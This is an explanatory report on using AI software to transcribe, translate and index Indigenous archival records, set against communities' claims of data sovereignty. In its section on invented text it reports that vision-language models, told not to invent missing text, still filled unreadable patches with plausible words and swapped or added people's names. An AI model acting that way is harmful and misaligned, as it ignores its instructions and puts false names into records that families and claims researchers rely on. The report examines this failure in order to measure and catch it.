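# AI transcription and translation of Indigenous archival collections, and community control over them

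## Indigenous records in archives and the AI tools applied to them

Archives, libraries and museums hold millions of pages written by or about Indigenous people, including newspapers, letters, traditional stories, government files, school registers, and the notebooks of missionaries and anthropologists. An Indigenous archival collection is any body of such records held by one of these institutions. Until recently, few people could make much use of these collections. A reader had to get to the building or a microfilm copy, work out which box to ask for, and decipher the handwriting, sometimes in a language with only a few thousand speakers left. Software now does much of this work. Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text, transcribe old typescript and handwriting. Other programs pick out the names in a transcript or translate it into English.

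The Indigenous people described in archival records often had no say in what was written down or where the records ended up, and many of their descendants want a say in what happens to the records next. Their claim, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, applies to every step of the processing.

### Records by Indigenous people and records about them

Hawaiians wrote and printed their own record in the Hawaiian-language newspapers. Missionaries introduced reading and writing in the 1820s, and within a generation, according to Hawaii Public Radio (2016), the population was largely literate. The first newspaper, *Ka Lama Hawaii*, appeared in 1834, and the first one owned and edited by Hawaiians followed in 1861. In 1865 the historian S. M. Kamakau wrote in a Hawaiian-language newspaper that "it is not for the foreigner to teach me the history of my people". More than a hundred titles came out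 before the last one closed in 1948. According to Kamehameha Schools' *Digital Collections*, they filled around 125,000 newspaper pages, equivalent to some 1.5 million letter-size pages.

The Department of Indian Affairs and its predecessors kept Canada's Indian Affairs files from the 1700s on. Researchers call the files RG10, after their record-group number in the national archives. They contain millions of items, including letters, diaries, survey plans and school records. Officials wrote them to govern and watch First Nations (the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis), and filed them by agency and departmental procedure, with little regard for which nation they concerned. Some school files give the results of a child's medical examination, or note whether the child had syphilis on admission. There is no evidence that parents knew of or agreed to the examinations.

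Many collections contain Indigenous people's words produced as part of an outsider's project. Queen's Gazette's *From royal libraries to digital futures* describes ten editions of the Church of England's *Book of Common Prayer* in Kanyen'kéha (Mohawk), published between 1715 and 1875. The editions came out of colonial relationships that harmed the Mohawk, but they also preserve a century and a half of the written language. Who wrote a text down can matter a great deal, because the law mostly gives rights to the writer.

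### How the pages left, and why many of them are open

Ernest Westlake, an English gentleman scholar, travelled around Tasmania by bicycle, boat and train from 1908 to 1910. He collected 13,033 Aboriginal stone implements and filled notebooks with interviews with settlers' descendants and with Aboriginal people, who call themselves Palawa. Jones and Taylor (2024) explain in *Beyond access* that he believed he was salvaging the remnants of a people who had disappeared. Many collectors of the period assumed the same, which partly explains the absence of consent, since someone who thinks a community has disappeared has little reason to ask how its members will want their words used in the future. Westlake's papers have been in the Pitt Rivers Museum, Oxford, since 1923. The Palawa had not disappeared, and the notebooks are now a key source for palawa kani, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's programme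 to reconstruct a language from the island's historical word lists.

Palawa people had little say in how the notebooks were copied and published. An Australian copying project microfilmed the notebooks, and the palawa kani researchers first worked from printouts of that film. In 1991 the historian N. J. B. Plomley published an edition in which he cut and reordered passages without saying where. Jones, Taylor and a colleague put the whole archive online in 2013. Taylor had consulted Palawa elders as individuals for years, but the site's design followed archival standards and the wishes of the two Oxford museums involved. Jones and Taylor now concede that their guide improved access but returned no ownership or control to Palawa people. They planned to rebuild it with the community as co-designer.

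Canada's Indian Affairs officials gathered correspondence from across the country in Ottawa, so records of a family's history could be thousands of kilometres from the family. The files became public through routine administrative decisions. In 1967 the federal government cut the waiting period for access to its records from fifty years to thirty. In 1971 the office of the Commissioner on Indian Claims asked the national archives to film the Indian Affairs files, known as RG10, so that bands could research their own treaty rights. Filming began in 1973, and the archives later put scans of the film online. But nobody seems to have considered the personal information in the school files, which include records of some children who may still be alive. Once the files were public, university researchers could take health details from them without ethics board review.

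Other collections enter the public domain when their copyright expires, and anyone may then copy them. Copyright generally belongs to whoever wrote the words down, and the storyteller ordinarily acquires none. In *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with public-domain pages of traditional stories that the Lakota linguist Ella Deloria typed in the 1930s, with word-by-word translations and notes on cultural practices. Some tribal members hold that the general public should not have access to these pages at all.

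### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, their knowledge and their lands. The term came into wider use after a July 2015 workshop in Canberra of scholars, Indigenous organisations and officials from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Kukutai and Taylor write in *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples* that governments and multinational companies had until then dominated discussion of "data sovereignty", which was mostly about which state's law applied to which data. The workshop's legal basis was the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The Declaration does not bind states until they write it into their own law.

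The practice of data sovereignty is older than the term. First Nations in Canada had already drawn up and trademarked OCAP, their principles of ownership, control, access and possession, in response to many bad experiences with researchers. O'Neal (2026), in *Global Information Resurgence*, traces the practice further back, to the campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s in which Native American tribes needed historical and legal records to fight for federal recognition. In 1978 Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, called this need "the Right to Know" and argued that treaties obliged the United States to meet it. He was demanding more access, while later documents from the same movement, such as the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials of 2006, deal with protecting collections held by others. Data sovereignty is therefore not the same as secrecy.

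The idea's application to archives is less settled. The Canberra group focused mainly on censuses and official statistics, and Kukutai and Taylor left legal and technological questions for later. O'Neal argues that the concept should cover documents, photographs, songs and stories, and criticises the field, which centres on health and social science, for marginalising decades of archival work. The May 2025 draft of *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, defines Indigenous data broadly, as information in any format that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". The Expert Mechanism issued the final study that August. An Indian agent's letter fits this definition, and so, presumably, does a machine transcript of the letter. The CARE principles of 2019 (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility,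 ethics) put the claim into a form that data holders can apply.

Privacy law protects identifiable people, usually living ones, so an archive that removes names is freed from most of its duty under that law. Data sovereignty concerns a people as a whole, and the *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Summit June 2018 Briefing Paper* (2018) centres it on collective rights. New Zealand's statistics office, for instance, links census records to other government data and anonymises the result. This may protect each individual's privacy, but it leaves open what rights an iwi (a Māori tribe) has over records of its members. Similarly, a traditional story may name no living person and so fall outside privacy law, even though the community has firm rules on who may hear it.

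Copyright protects particular wording for a limited term, and its owner can sell it, whereas an Indigenous people's claim covers the knowledge behind the wording and does not expire. Copyright can also work against a community. Wright and colleagues report that the "Standard" Lakota spelling system is controversial, partly because its creator, the Lakota Language Consortium, is an outside organization that sought copyrights over cultural materials.

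One difficulty with the idea is deciding who the "people" are. Canada's officials applied the same policies to many communities at once, so a single RG10 file may concern several nations, which may not agree about it. Not every community claims full authority over all its data, either. Kukutai and Taylor summarise the position of Whakatōhea, an iwi in the Bay of Plenty, as being that only culturally sensitive data might be wholly sovereign, with authority over the rest partly shared.

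### From page to searchable text

Each step in the processing of a collection leaves behind something that did not exist before.

Scanning produces an image of a page. Wright and colleagues scanned 1,137 historical manuscript pages with an overhead scanner. Anyone with an image file can copy it, but a computer cannot search the text in it, and only a person who reads both the handwriting and the language can understand much of it.

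The next step is **line finding**, in which a program draws a box around each line of writing and cuts the image into strips. This is done because the small models in the Lakota study, once trained, read strips far better than whole pages. The Lakota team's automatic tool sometimes cut off the marks above letters or missed handwritten notes, and later steps cannot read what is missing from the strips. Field notebooks are harder still. *From Manuscript to Machine*, from PARADISEC, an archive of recordings and notes on Pacific languages and cultures, describes pages with the lines of a song on one side, an English version opposite and general notes at the bottom. Without ruled lines between these three sections, the software usually fails to separate them, though a person sees them at once.

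**Text recognition** turns each strip into characters. It is called optical character recognition (OCR) for print and handwritten text recognition (HTR) for handwriting. The result is a draft transcript that a person has to correct, and the number of errors varies enormously by language and handwriting. Some tools also record the position of every word, so that a search can highlight it on the image. When the PARADISEC researcher timed the work on one messy collection, correcting the machine's draft was only marginally quicker than typing from scratch.

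The corrected pages can also be used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples from the task at hand. The resulting model is shaped by a particular community's pages, but someone outside the community may hold it. Transkribus, a widely used commercial service, keeps the models its customers train (Active History, *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription*, 2026).

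**Entity extraction** marks the people, places, groups and dates in a transcript, and software can then link them in a graph. In Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), Jacob Polay describes how he turned 20,000 early modern documents into a graph of 218,000 entities and 692,000 relationships. He could then ask how Caribbean ginger exports changed over sixty years, a question he could not answer from any single page. The same method could do harm if applied to Indian Affairs files, because it could link a child's name to a diagnosis, a school and a living family.

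**Translation** produces a second text for different readers. Lakota has around 2,000 speakers, most of them elders, so a good English version of a Lakota story would make its possible audience many thousands of times larger. Wright and colleagues did not automate translation, because doing it by hand is useful practice for people learning the language. They automated only the stage that was delaying the work.

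Publishing the text on the web or indexing it in a database makes it available to searchers and to other software. AI developers have a direct interest in such text. Chloë Farr, writing for Active History, traces the recent boom in text recognition to companies that had trained their models on all the available web data and turned to physical documents for more.

One person can now run much of this sequence. Thanyehténhas (Nathan Brinklow), a scholar of Kanyen'kéha at Queen's University in Ontario, had no background in software development, but in about ten weeks he built a platform for the Mohawk prayer books by describing what he wanted to a language model. The platform shows page images beside the text and lets users search for a word across editions. He refines the recognition models himself, and a person checks each page against the original.

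With each step in this sequence, a record becomes easier to copy and keeps less information about its origins. A reading-room rule on a box of notebooks does not automatically carry over to a transcript, still less to a row in a database. Somebody has to add the rule to each new version, for example with Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, digital tags in which a community states its conditions for a record.

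### Who needs the pages read, and who wants some left closed

There is a strong case for finding and reading these pages, and Indigenous people make much of that case themselves. In Hawaii, the Bishop Museum's *He Aupuni Palapala* project, with the Hawaiian organisation Awaiaulu, set out to catalogue the surviving newspapers, make the clearest pages searchable by word and put them online for free. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs runs the database that hosts them. In *New Digitization of Ka Hoku o Hawaii Microfilms*, Hannahs reports the museum's view that this kind of access has helped people add to, and in some cases rewrite, histories and scientific findings.

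Full-text search might make land-claim research much less tedious. Searching the national archives' catalogue for the Yellow Quill Band, a First Nation that joined Treaty 4 in 1876, brings up fewer than a hundred RG10 records, because the search matches only titles that clerks wrote long ago. A search for "Treaty 4" brings up 2,400, and researchers must open many of them to learn which ones mention the band. A machine transcript would let them search for the name inside the files.

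Lakota tribal members have asked for something different from the Hawaiian model, and the archive that Wright and colleagues hope to support is for internal tribal use only. The researchers published brief examples but withheld the page images, full transcripts and source links, although copyright law would have allowed them to publish all of this material. They describe such restrictions as a response to past and continuing colonial exploitation. Other restrictions concern the people named in the records. Canada's National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the residential school records, gave a committee of Indigenous scholars and community representatives control over access to the most harmful school files, even though the national archives had already posted them online.

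Historians reasonably worry about such limits. Canadian access and privacy laws have at times blocked legitimate research, and a government could use new restrictions to withhold evidence that First Nations need against it. The risk depends largely on who decides. A committee that answers to the affected communities has less incentive than a ministry to hide the ministry's past conduct, though it too will sometimes refuse requests it should grant.

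A community can use the software to bring its stories into its own classrooms while keeping them off the open web. Wright and colleagues used only models small enough to run on ordinary computers, so that pages need not pass through a company's servers. Chan (2026) reports in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* that the Wiikwemkoong First Nation in Ontario has installed its own small data centre, where it keeps video recordings of people speaking their language. Local machines are less help with pages that no outsider should see, because someone still has to check the transcript, and that person may be an outsider.

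## How software reads handwriting and old typescript

Anyone checking a machine transcript needs to know how many mistakes to expect and what kind. A fluent reader will notice a missing accent at once but may overlook a plausible but incorrect surname.

Older programs find the lines of text in one stage and read them in another, and users train the reading stage on samples of their own documents. Transkribus grew out of this approach. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries briefly describes the history of this approach in Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*.

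Vision-language models write a transcript one piece of text at a time. At each step, the model calculates which piece is most probable given the image and the words it has already produced, so it can use context to fill in a letter hidden by a smudge. This works best in languages that are common in the model's training data, and Lakota and Kwak'wala are very rare there.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a transcript is the character error rate, or CER. Someone first types out a correct version of the page. A program then finds the smallest number of single-character changes that separate the machine's version from the correct one, and divides it by the length of the correct version:

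CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong characters (substitutions), D the number the machine left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of characters in the correct text.

Wright and colleagues print a Lakota sentence that begins *Waŋná akhé t'é blézešni*. These four words have 23 characters, counting the spaces and the apostrophe. If the software returns *Wanna akhe t'e blezesni*, it has lost four accents and the mark on the š, and has replaced ŋ, which shows that the vowel before it is nasal, with an ordinary n. Those six substitutions give a character error rate (CER) of 6/23, or 26%. The word error rate is 100%, since every word contains a mistake. If a badly drawn box around the text also cuts off the last word, there are four substitutions and nine deletions, and the CER rises to 57%.

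CER also depends on how errors are counted. A computer can store á as one character or as an a followed by a separate accent, and a program that compares one form with the other will mark correct letters as wrong. Wright and colleagues converted everything to the single-character form before they counted. Other teams ignore capitalization or punctuation. CERs from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

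### Training on a few pages of Lakota

The Lakota team typed out 44 pages to train and test the software on. Thirty came from Ella Deloria's typescripts, where the diacritics (the marks above, below or beside letters) had to be added by hand after typing. The other 14 came from cleanly printed teaching materials. The pages contained 889 lines and about 45,000 characters, a little over half of them in Lakota and the rest in English. Lakota words in Deloria's spelling had about three times as many diacritics as those in the teaching materials.

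The team had only 44 pages, so they used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the pages into ten groups with a similar mix of documents, trained on eight (about 35 pages), used one to monitor the training, and tested on the last. They rotated the groups until every page had been used to test a model that had not trained on it.

The first models tested had no Lakota training. GLM-OCR, the best of the small open models, had a character error rate of 17.1%. Transkribus's ready-made model did slightly better, at 15.7%, while Tesseract, a long-established free program, had a rate of 32.6%. These averages include the English text, which the software read much better. GLM-OCR got 31% of the characters wrong on Deloria's Lakota pages.

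Nearly all of the trouble was with diacritics. GLM-OCR misread fewer than 3% of the plain letters in Deloria's typescript but missed 85% of the diacritics, which she had added by hand.

The team then compared several ways of using the training pages. One was to have a language model correct the first draft without referring back to the page. Given the draft *akhe*, for example, the model would have to infer from the training examples that the word should be *akhé*. With so few examples, the best of these text-only correctors still left a CER of 10.6%.

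Fine-tuning the vision-language model itself worked much better. The team left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added numbers alongside it, which takes little computing power. GLM-OCR reached a CER of 4.4% when trained to read images of lines directly. Training it to correct its own first draft, using both the draft and the image, lowered the CER to 3.9%, the lowest in the study.

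Wright and colleagues nevertheless recommend direct reading for most uses, since a half-point improvement hardly justifies an extra stage. Pages that mix languages may be an exception. On Deloria's mixed Lakota and English pages, direct reading had a character error rate of 8.8%, against 4.0% for the corrector. Wright and colleagues suspect that the directly trained models sometimes left out the Lakota or added words.

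Transkribus only got down to 12.2% after training on the same pages. The comparison is slightly unfair to Transkribus, because the trained version started from a different base model than the ready-made one, and the team supplied its own line boxes instead of using the service's line finder.

The most useful result in practice is how few pages the models needed for training. The team trained them on between one and 35 pages, repeating each amount a hundred times with different pages. One page was enough to improve the image-based corrector. Four pages brought its CER below 10%, and nine brought it to about 5%, only one percentage point worse than the full set. The text-only correctors needed 18 pages to beat the untrained software. One person who reads the language could manage nine pages, and a community could do this before deciding whether the rest of the collection is worth processing.

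Faded ink had little effect on accuracy for Lakota text. The directly trained model's CER was 5.2% on the lines with the strongest contrast and 5.5% on those with the weakest.

### When the software has to find the lines

All of these figures come from lines boxed by hand. Community projects that use Transkribus correct the boxes by hand, but this is too slow to be practical for a thousand pages. Wright and colleagues therefore ran the same models on lines found by Kraken, an open-source program, and on whole pages.

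| System | Lines boxed by hand | Lines found automatically | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, untrained | 15.7% | not tested | 18.2% |
| GLM-OCR, untrained | 17.1% | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| Transkribus, trained | 12.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Text-only corrector, trained | 10.6% | 13.2% | not tested |
| GLM-OCR, trained to read directly | 4.4% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-OCR, trained to correct a draft | 3.9% | 7.0% | 12.3% |

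Automatic line-finding nearly doubled the lowest error rate and eliminated the corrector's advantage over direct reading. A full page of Deloria's Lakota has about 1,500 characters, so a character error rate (CER) of 7% means roughly a hundred corrections. Whole-page reading was worse still, at about 12%, probably because 35 pages give a model only 35 training examples, while the same pages cut into lines give it several hundred.

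The team trained its line-reading models only on hand-drawn boxes. Training them on the clipped and crooked strips that Kraken produces might help them read such strips better.

The study covered no purely handwritten manuscripts and only two of more than ten Lakota spelling systems. It also did not test the large commercial models or measure whether the drafts save anyone time. A lower CER does not guarantee time savings. The PARADISEC researcher found that correcting a draft of messy field notes took almost as long as typing them. In Canada, researchers working on Kwak'wala have run a user study of time savings, *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023). A Lakota project could use the same design because it does not depend on the language.

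### Printed books in Kwak'wala and eight languages of Latin America

Kwak'wala is spoken on northern Vancouver Island and the mainland opposite. Over fifty years, George Hunt and the anthropologist Franz Boas published eleven volumes of texts in it, using a script so crowded with marks that few people can now read it. The volumes are printed, so the letter shapes are regular, but a page may contain two languages, drawings, two columns and numbers in the margin.

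*Developing a Mixed-Methods Pipeline for Community-Oriented Digitization of Kwak'wala Legacy Texts* (Agarwal, Rosenblum and Anastasopoulos, 2025) describes a process that starts with a draft transcription from Google Vision, a commercial service. A small classifier, trained on a thousand sentences in each language, then separates the Kwak'wala from the English. The program hides the clutter (the English, the numbers and some of the punctuation), runs a text-only correction model on the remaining Kwak'wala, and restores what it hid. Finally, it converts the Kwak'wala into a modern spelling.

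On sample pages from a 1902 book, the pipeline cut the character error rate (CER) from 43% to 18%. On pages from a 1909 book, it cut the rate from 33% to 15%. A separate score for layout mistakes, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 25 to 2 for the 1902 book and from 18 to 3 for the 1909 book. The layout gains are impressive, but about one character in six is still wrong, so the text needs a great deal of work from someone who knows the language.

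The same correction model had done far better in earlier tests. Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues introduced it in *Lexically Aware Semi-Supervised Learning for OCR Post-Correction* (2021), using 262 transcribed lines from a single Boas book. It cut the character error rate from an older system's 7.9% to a little under 4%. The gap is probably due to the messier pages, much as automatic line-finding worsened the best Lakota figures. A faulty copy of the model does not explain it, because Agarwal and colleagues reproduced the original results before turning to other books.

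The 2025 figures could slightly overstate the quality of the pipeline's output. The team made its reference pages by correcting that output against the scans, so any mistake the corrector missed would have counted as correct.

The team sent a draft of a 1921 volume to fifty community members and academics, and learned from their feedback that readers valued things the processing had dropped, such as the line numbers that Boas cites in his dictionary and grammar. The character error rate (CER) might never have reflected this loss. With the numbers restored, a learner can again look up a word in the dictionary and find the sentence where it occurs.

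*AILLA-OCR* (Agarwal and Anastasopoulos, 2025) tested Google Vision on typed pages in eight languages from the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America. Fourteen computer science graduate students, who did not need to know the languages, corrected 340 pages for about $750. The uncorrected drafts had an average character error rate (CER) of 5.8%, ranging from 1.4% for Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, to 10.6% for Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala. Both languages have around 600,000 speakers, so the number of speakers does not explain the difference. The paper puts the threshold for comfortable reading at about 2%, which only the Tzeltal pages met.

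The eight languages were also among the easier cases. The researchers picked languages with permissive licences, typed documents and diacritics that an English keyboard can produce, which excluded many of the scripts that are hardest for software to read. Only one person corrected each page, and the lead author, who reviewed all the work, identified the Indigenous-language passages partly by elimination. People who do not know a language can copy its letters quite accurately, but they cannot tell when a word is impossible.

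### Handwriting

Software now reads English handwriting very well. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) found that general-purpose models had character error rates between 5.7% and 7% on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A year later, Humphries and his colleagues measured a rate of 1.67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a similar collection of about 10,000 words.

In Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries describes removing most of the remaining errors. He ran two more models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, over the same pages and marked every word on which either differed from the first transcript. The 374 marked places included 106 of the 139 remaining errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. A person had to check only about 4% of the text. The other 33 errors remained because all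 three models had made the same mistake. In about a third of these cases, they had modernised the spelling, for example writing "Moose" where the original has "Mooss".

That kind of mistake could be worse in records about Indigenous people. Clerks wrote Indigenous names by ear, in spellings that occur nowhere else, and all the models are likely to "correct" an unusual spelling in the same way.

The cross-checking method also depends on having several good models for the language, and for most Indigenous languages there may not be even one. A reader of Humphries's article who works on Polish manuscripts commented that no other model came close to Gemini on them, so he could only compare two versions of Gemini.

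Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, argue that claims to have solved handwriting recognition rest mostly on tests with clean, modern pages in English or Chinese. They assembled 453 images in 29 languages, nearly two thirds of them handwritten, and found that accuracy varied greatly between kinds of document. It also varied widely between models. On the same ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 5%, Claude Opus 4.5 14%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 42% and a small model from the French company Mistral 904%. A CER above 100% means the model added text, since it cannot misread or omit more characters than the page contains. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but accuracy may well still vary across languages.

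A small model with plenty of training data can outperform large models on a script they read poorly. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 130,000 pages of handwritten registers from Bangladesh. On registers from villages outside the training data, a reviewer would have to change 2–4% of the characters in its output, against 10–12% for Claude Opus 5.5 given worked examples. Hardly any Indigenous language has, or will ever have, that many transcribed pages.

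Smaller projects suggest ways around the shortage. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (Chung and Choi, 2025) describes a model trained only on 60,000 artificial images of words in Manchu, an endangered language of northeast China with its own script. The model read 98.3% of words correctly in artificial images and 93.1% in real handwritten documents. For Old Nepali manuscripts, *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) reports a CER of 4.9%, or about sixty wrong characters on an average page. Many of those manuscripts are royal edicts with a regular layout, which makes them easier to read than a field notebook.

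There is much less to report on handwriting in the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Transkribus' *HTR Models for Classical Nahuatl* announces three models for Mexican manuscripts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, by Francisco Cruz Ríos, Patricia Murrieta-Flores and Salvador Reyes Equiguas, but gives no error rates. For Spanish manuscripts of the same period, Murrieta-Flores's group has published error rates of about 5% to 14%, depending on the style of handwriting.

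A related project concerns colonial records in Paraguay that document enslaved Indigenous people and people of African descent. In *Recovering Hidden Histories*, Candela writes that he transcribed 6,000 pages by hand over fifteen years, and that he and Murrieta-Flores planned to use them in the first half of 2026 to adapt her group's models. The project page lists a target character error rate of at least 85%, which presumably means that at least 85% of characters should be correct. That would be an error rate of 15% or less, a modest goal. The page gives no results yet.

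Accuracy figures are harder to find for writing systems invented by Indigenous people. Cherokee speakers have used Sequoyah's syllabary in everyday letters. Hidden Literacies' *Illegibility of Handwritten Documents* discusses one that Walter Duncan wrote to his mother from an Oklahoma prison in 1951. Each character in the syllabary stands for a syllable, so misreading one changes more of a word than a wrong letter would in English.

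Software can already read much of what English-speaking officials wrote about Indigenous people, but its accuracy on what Indigenous people wrote by hand in their own languages is mostly unknown. If archives process whatever the software can already read, the officials' version of events will become searchable first.

### Invented text

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) call a transcription error a hallucination if the text reads naturally but has no basis in the image or contradicts it. For example, software hallucinates if it writes a sensible word where the page has only a stain, but not if it mistakes a blurred e for a c, which is an ordinary recognition error.

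One study used an archive in Uruguay that resembles Canada's Indian Affairs files in some ways. It holds more than three million microfilmed pages, most of them produced by government agencies during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and people use it to investigate what the state did to its victims. The country's human rights institution released 175 page images for research. The team tested 17 recognition systems on them, including GLM-OCR, the model behind the best Lakota results. Because the archive is sensitive, the team used only software that could run on its own machines.

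Some failures were easy to see. Models skipped whole blocks of text or, often at a long row of dots, began repeating the same characters. Other failures left a clean, readable transcript. Models added people to lists of names, even where the typing was clear. In other documents they replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. The prompt included instructions not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible, but most models filled an unreadable patch with plausible words anyway. Different models filled the same patch with different words, which strongly suggests that the words came from the models' training and not from the page.

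CER doesn't reflect this because it gives every character the same weight. If a clerk wrote "Martha" on a school register page of 1,200 characters and the software writes "Mary", the three character changes add only a quarter of a percentage point to the CER, but the transcript now names a different child. By contrast, a program that strips every accent from a page of Lakota might have a CER of 25%, yet a fluent speaker could restore many of the accents from memory.

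A low median error rate can hide serious failures on individual pages. The Qwen 3.6 model, in the mode where it reasons before answering, had the lowest median character error rate (CER), 1.7%, but its mean was 11.2% because it failed badly on a few pages. DocTR, a traditional program, had a median of 5.7% but a slightly better mean, 10.2%. Gardella and colleagues conclude that vision-language models consistently beat traditional programs, but their results clearly support this only for the median. An archive that cannot tell which pages went wrong might reasonably prefer the program with more predictable mistakes.

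Humphries found no invented passages in his 10,000 words of English and thinks the problem has largely disappeared in the newest models. His evidence is good for the kind of document he tested, and it is compatible with the findings of Gardella and colleagues, who worked with smaller models and much dirtier images. But *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes a test of larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on Chinese newspapers of the 1940s, where articles wrap around one another. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to follow an article, they produced believable stories that the newspaper had never printed. Old newspapers in Indigenous languages, with their columns and articles that break off, may be closer to this case than to a single handwritten letter.

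The Lakota study shows signs of the same problem. When the team trained models to read directly from a single page of examples, the number of added characters rose sharply, which the team considers a likely sign of invented text. Gardella and colleagues also noticed that one model, Surya, tended to read ambiguous Spanish words as English. Models can presumably make the same mistake with Lakota, which has far less text online than Spanish.

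Software can help find some of these errors. Munim and colleagues used the probabilities that their model assigned to its own output to decide how carefully a person should check each page. About half of the register index pages passed the threshold for a quick check, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct. But a model can assign a high probability to a name that is not on the page, and nobody has shown that this method catches invented names. Gardella and colleagues suggest testing whether it does. They also propose scoring names, dates and other key facts separately from the rest of the text, and combining traditional programs with vision-language models, since the two seem to make errors in different places. For now, an archive can at least keep the page image beside the transcript so that readers can check any name they doubt.

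### Choosing a spelling

A CER measures how far a transcript is from a correct one, so someone has to decide which spelling counts as correct. This is easy for a language with one settled spelling, but linguists and community members have written Lakota in more than ten orthographies over more than a century. Deloria marked the puff of air after a k with a sign like an apostrophe, while the "Standard" Lakota Orthography uses *kh*. Both spellings record the same sound, but a program that scores one against the other will count the differences as errors.

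The dispute over the "Standard" spelling is partly about the copyright claims of the organization that created it, but many community members also object to anyone setting a standard for a language that people speak in different ways. A spelling that fits one community's pronunciation can make another's look like a mistake, and children learn from school materials which one is "right".

The spelling is systematic, which makes it easier to teach, and communities such as Standing Rock adopted it for that reason. They softened the name by calling it the "Suggested" Lakota Orthography, which keeps the same initials.

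A project can settle this argument by accident through the way it sets up its software. If it trains a model only on "Standard" Lakota, the model may well turn Deloria's letters into modern ones or misread them. If the search box accepts only one spelling, a family that uses another may conclude that the archive has nothing for them. Wright and colleagues avoided some of this by transcribing each document in its own spelling. They also found little technical reason to choose one spelling over the other. On Deloria's Lakota text, a model trained on her pages alone and a model trained on both sets of documents each had a CER of 5.4%. The evidence for the other spelling is much more limited, because the only all-Lakota page in the teaching materials has fewer than 150 characters.

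A common spelling would still be useful, because small languages have little text, and splitting it among several orthographies leaves even less for each dictionary, search engine or language model. *A symbolic Perl algorithm for the unification of Nahuatl word spellings* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses linguistic rules to convert Nahuatl texts from several orthographies into one. But Nahuatl speakers have never agreed on a single spelling, and some of the differences between towns reflect differences in how people talk.

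Kwak'wala spelling is similarly divided. Northern communities use a system called U'mista and southern ones use SD-72, while Boas and Hunt's script survives mainly in the old books. Agarwal and colleagues convert the corrected text into U'mista, and the same step can produce SD-72. If their community partners consent, they plan to offer the finished texts in all three spellings to the archives that hold the Boas and Hunt manuscripts.

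This is probably the best arrangement, provided that the transcript in the original spelling is made first and kept. Rules can convert Deloria's spelling into any modern orthography whenever a community chooses one or changes its mind. Converting back may not be possible, since a modern spelling can merge two sounds that she wrote differently.

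## Finding names and places in government and school records

Even a transcript with mistakes can lead a reader to the right page. Land-claims researchers and families looking for a lost child usually start with a name or a place. If nobody has transcribed the microfilm, they have to guess which reel might mention that name or place and then read the whole reel.

### From a transcript to a table of names

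A program makes a transcript searchable by building an index like the one at the back of a book, except that it includes every word. When someone searches for "Kingston", the program lists the pages where the word occurs. It matches only the characters, so the results can mix pages about a schoolteacher called Kingston with pages about the city in Ontario. If the recognition software wrote "Kingslon" on one page, a search for the correct spelling will miss that page.

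Entity extraction automatically marks the people, places, groups and dates in a text. The program uses clues such as capital letters and nearby words. For example, "Mr" usually comes before a person's name, and "Reserve" often comes after a place name. It produces a table with a row for each mention, listing the text, its type and the page. Reconciliation then groups the rows that refer to the same person or place. The program might use spelling, date and location to match "J. S. Kingston" and "Mr Kingston" as one man.

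A table can list a letter under every name it contains, even though the letter itself is filed in only one box. Suppose a girl appears in a school register in 1911, a hospital account in 1913 and an Indian agent's letter in 1914. The department filed the three documents in different places, so someone who finds the register has no way of knowing about the others. Sorting the table by name brings the three entries together, and sorting it by home community lists the children from one place, whichever schools they attended.

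A reliable column for home community could help staff at Canada's National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the residential school records, pick out the pages that concern each community. Raymond Frogner, the centre's head of archives, told senators in March 2026 that communities ask him for the records of a school their children attended. But children from more than thirty communities may have gone to the same school, and he cannot send every community the same records (Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples, *Evidence*, 2026).

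LINCS's *Historical Indian Affairs Agents* is a table of 2,470 people who worked for the department between 1875 and 1916, with map coordinates. Benjamin Hoy gathered the data for a book about the Canada–United States border. A researcher who wants letters about a particular community can look up who the agent there was in, for example, 1890 and search for his name, which probably appears on many more pages than the name of anyone he wrote about. There seems to be no comparable public table of the First Nations people in the letters, and it is unclear whether there should be one.

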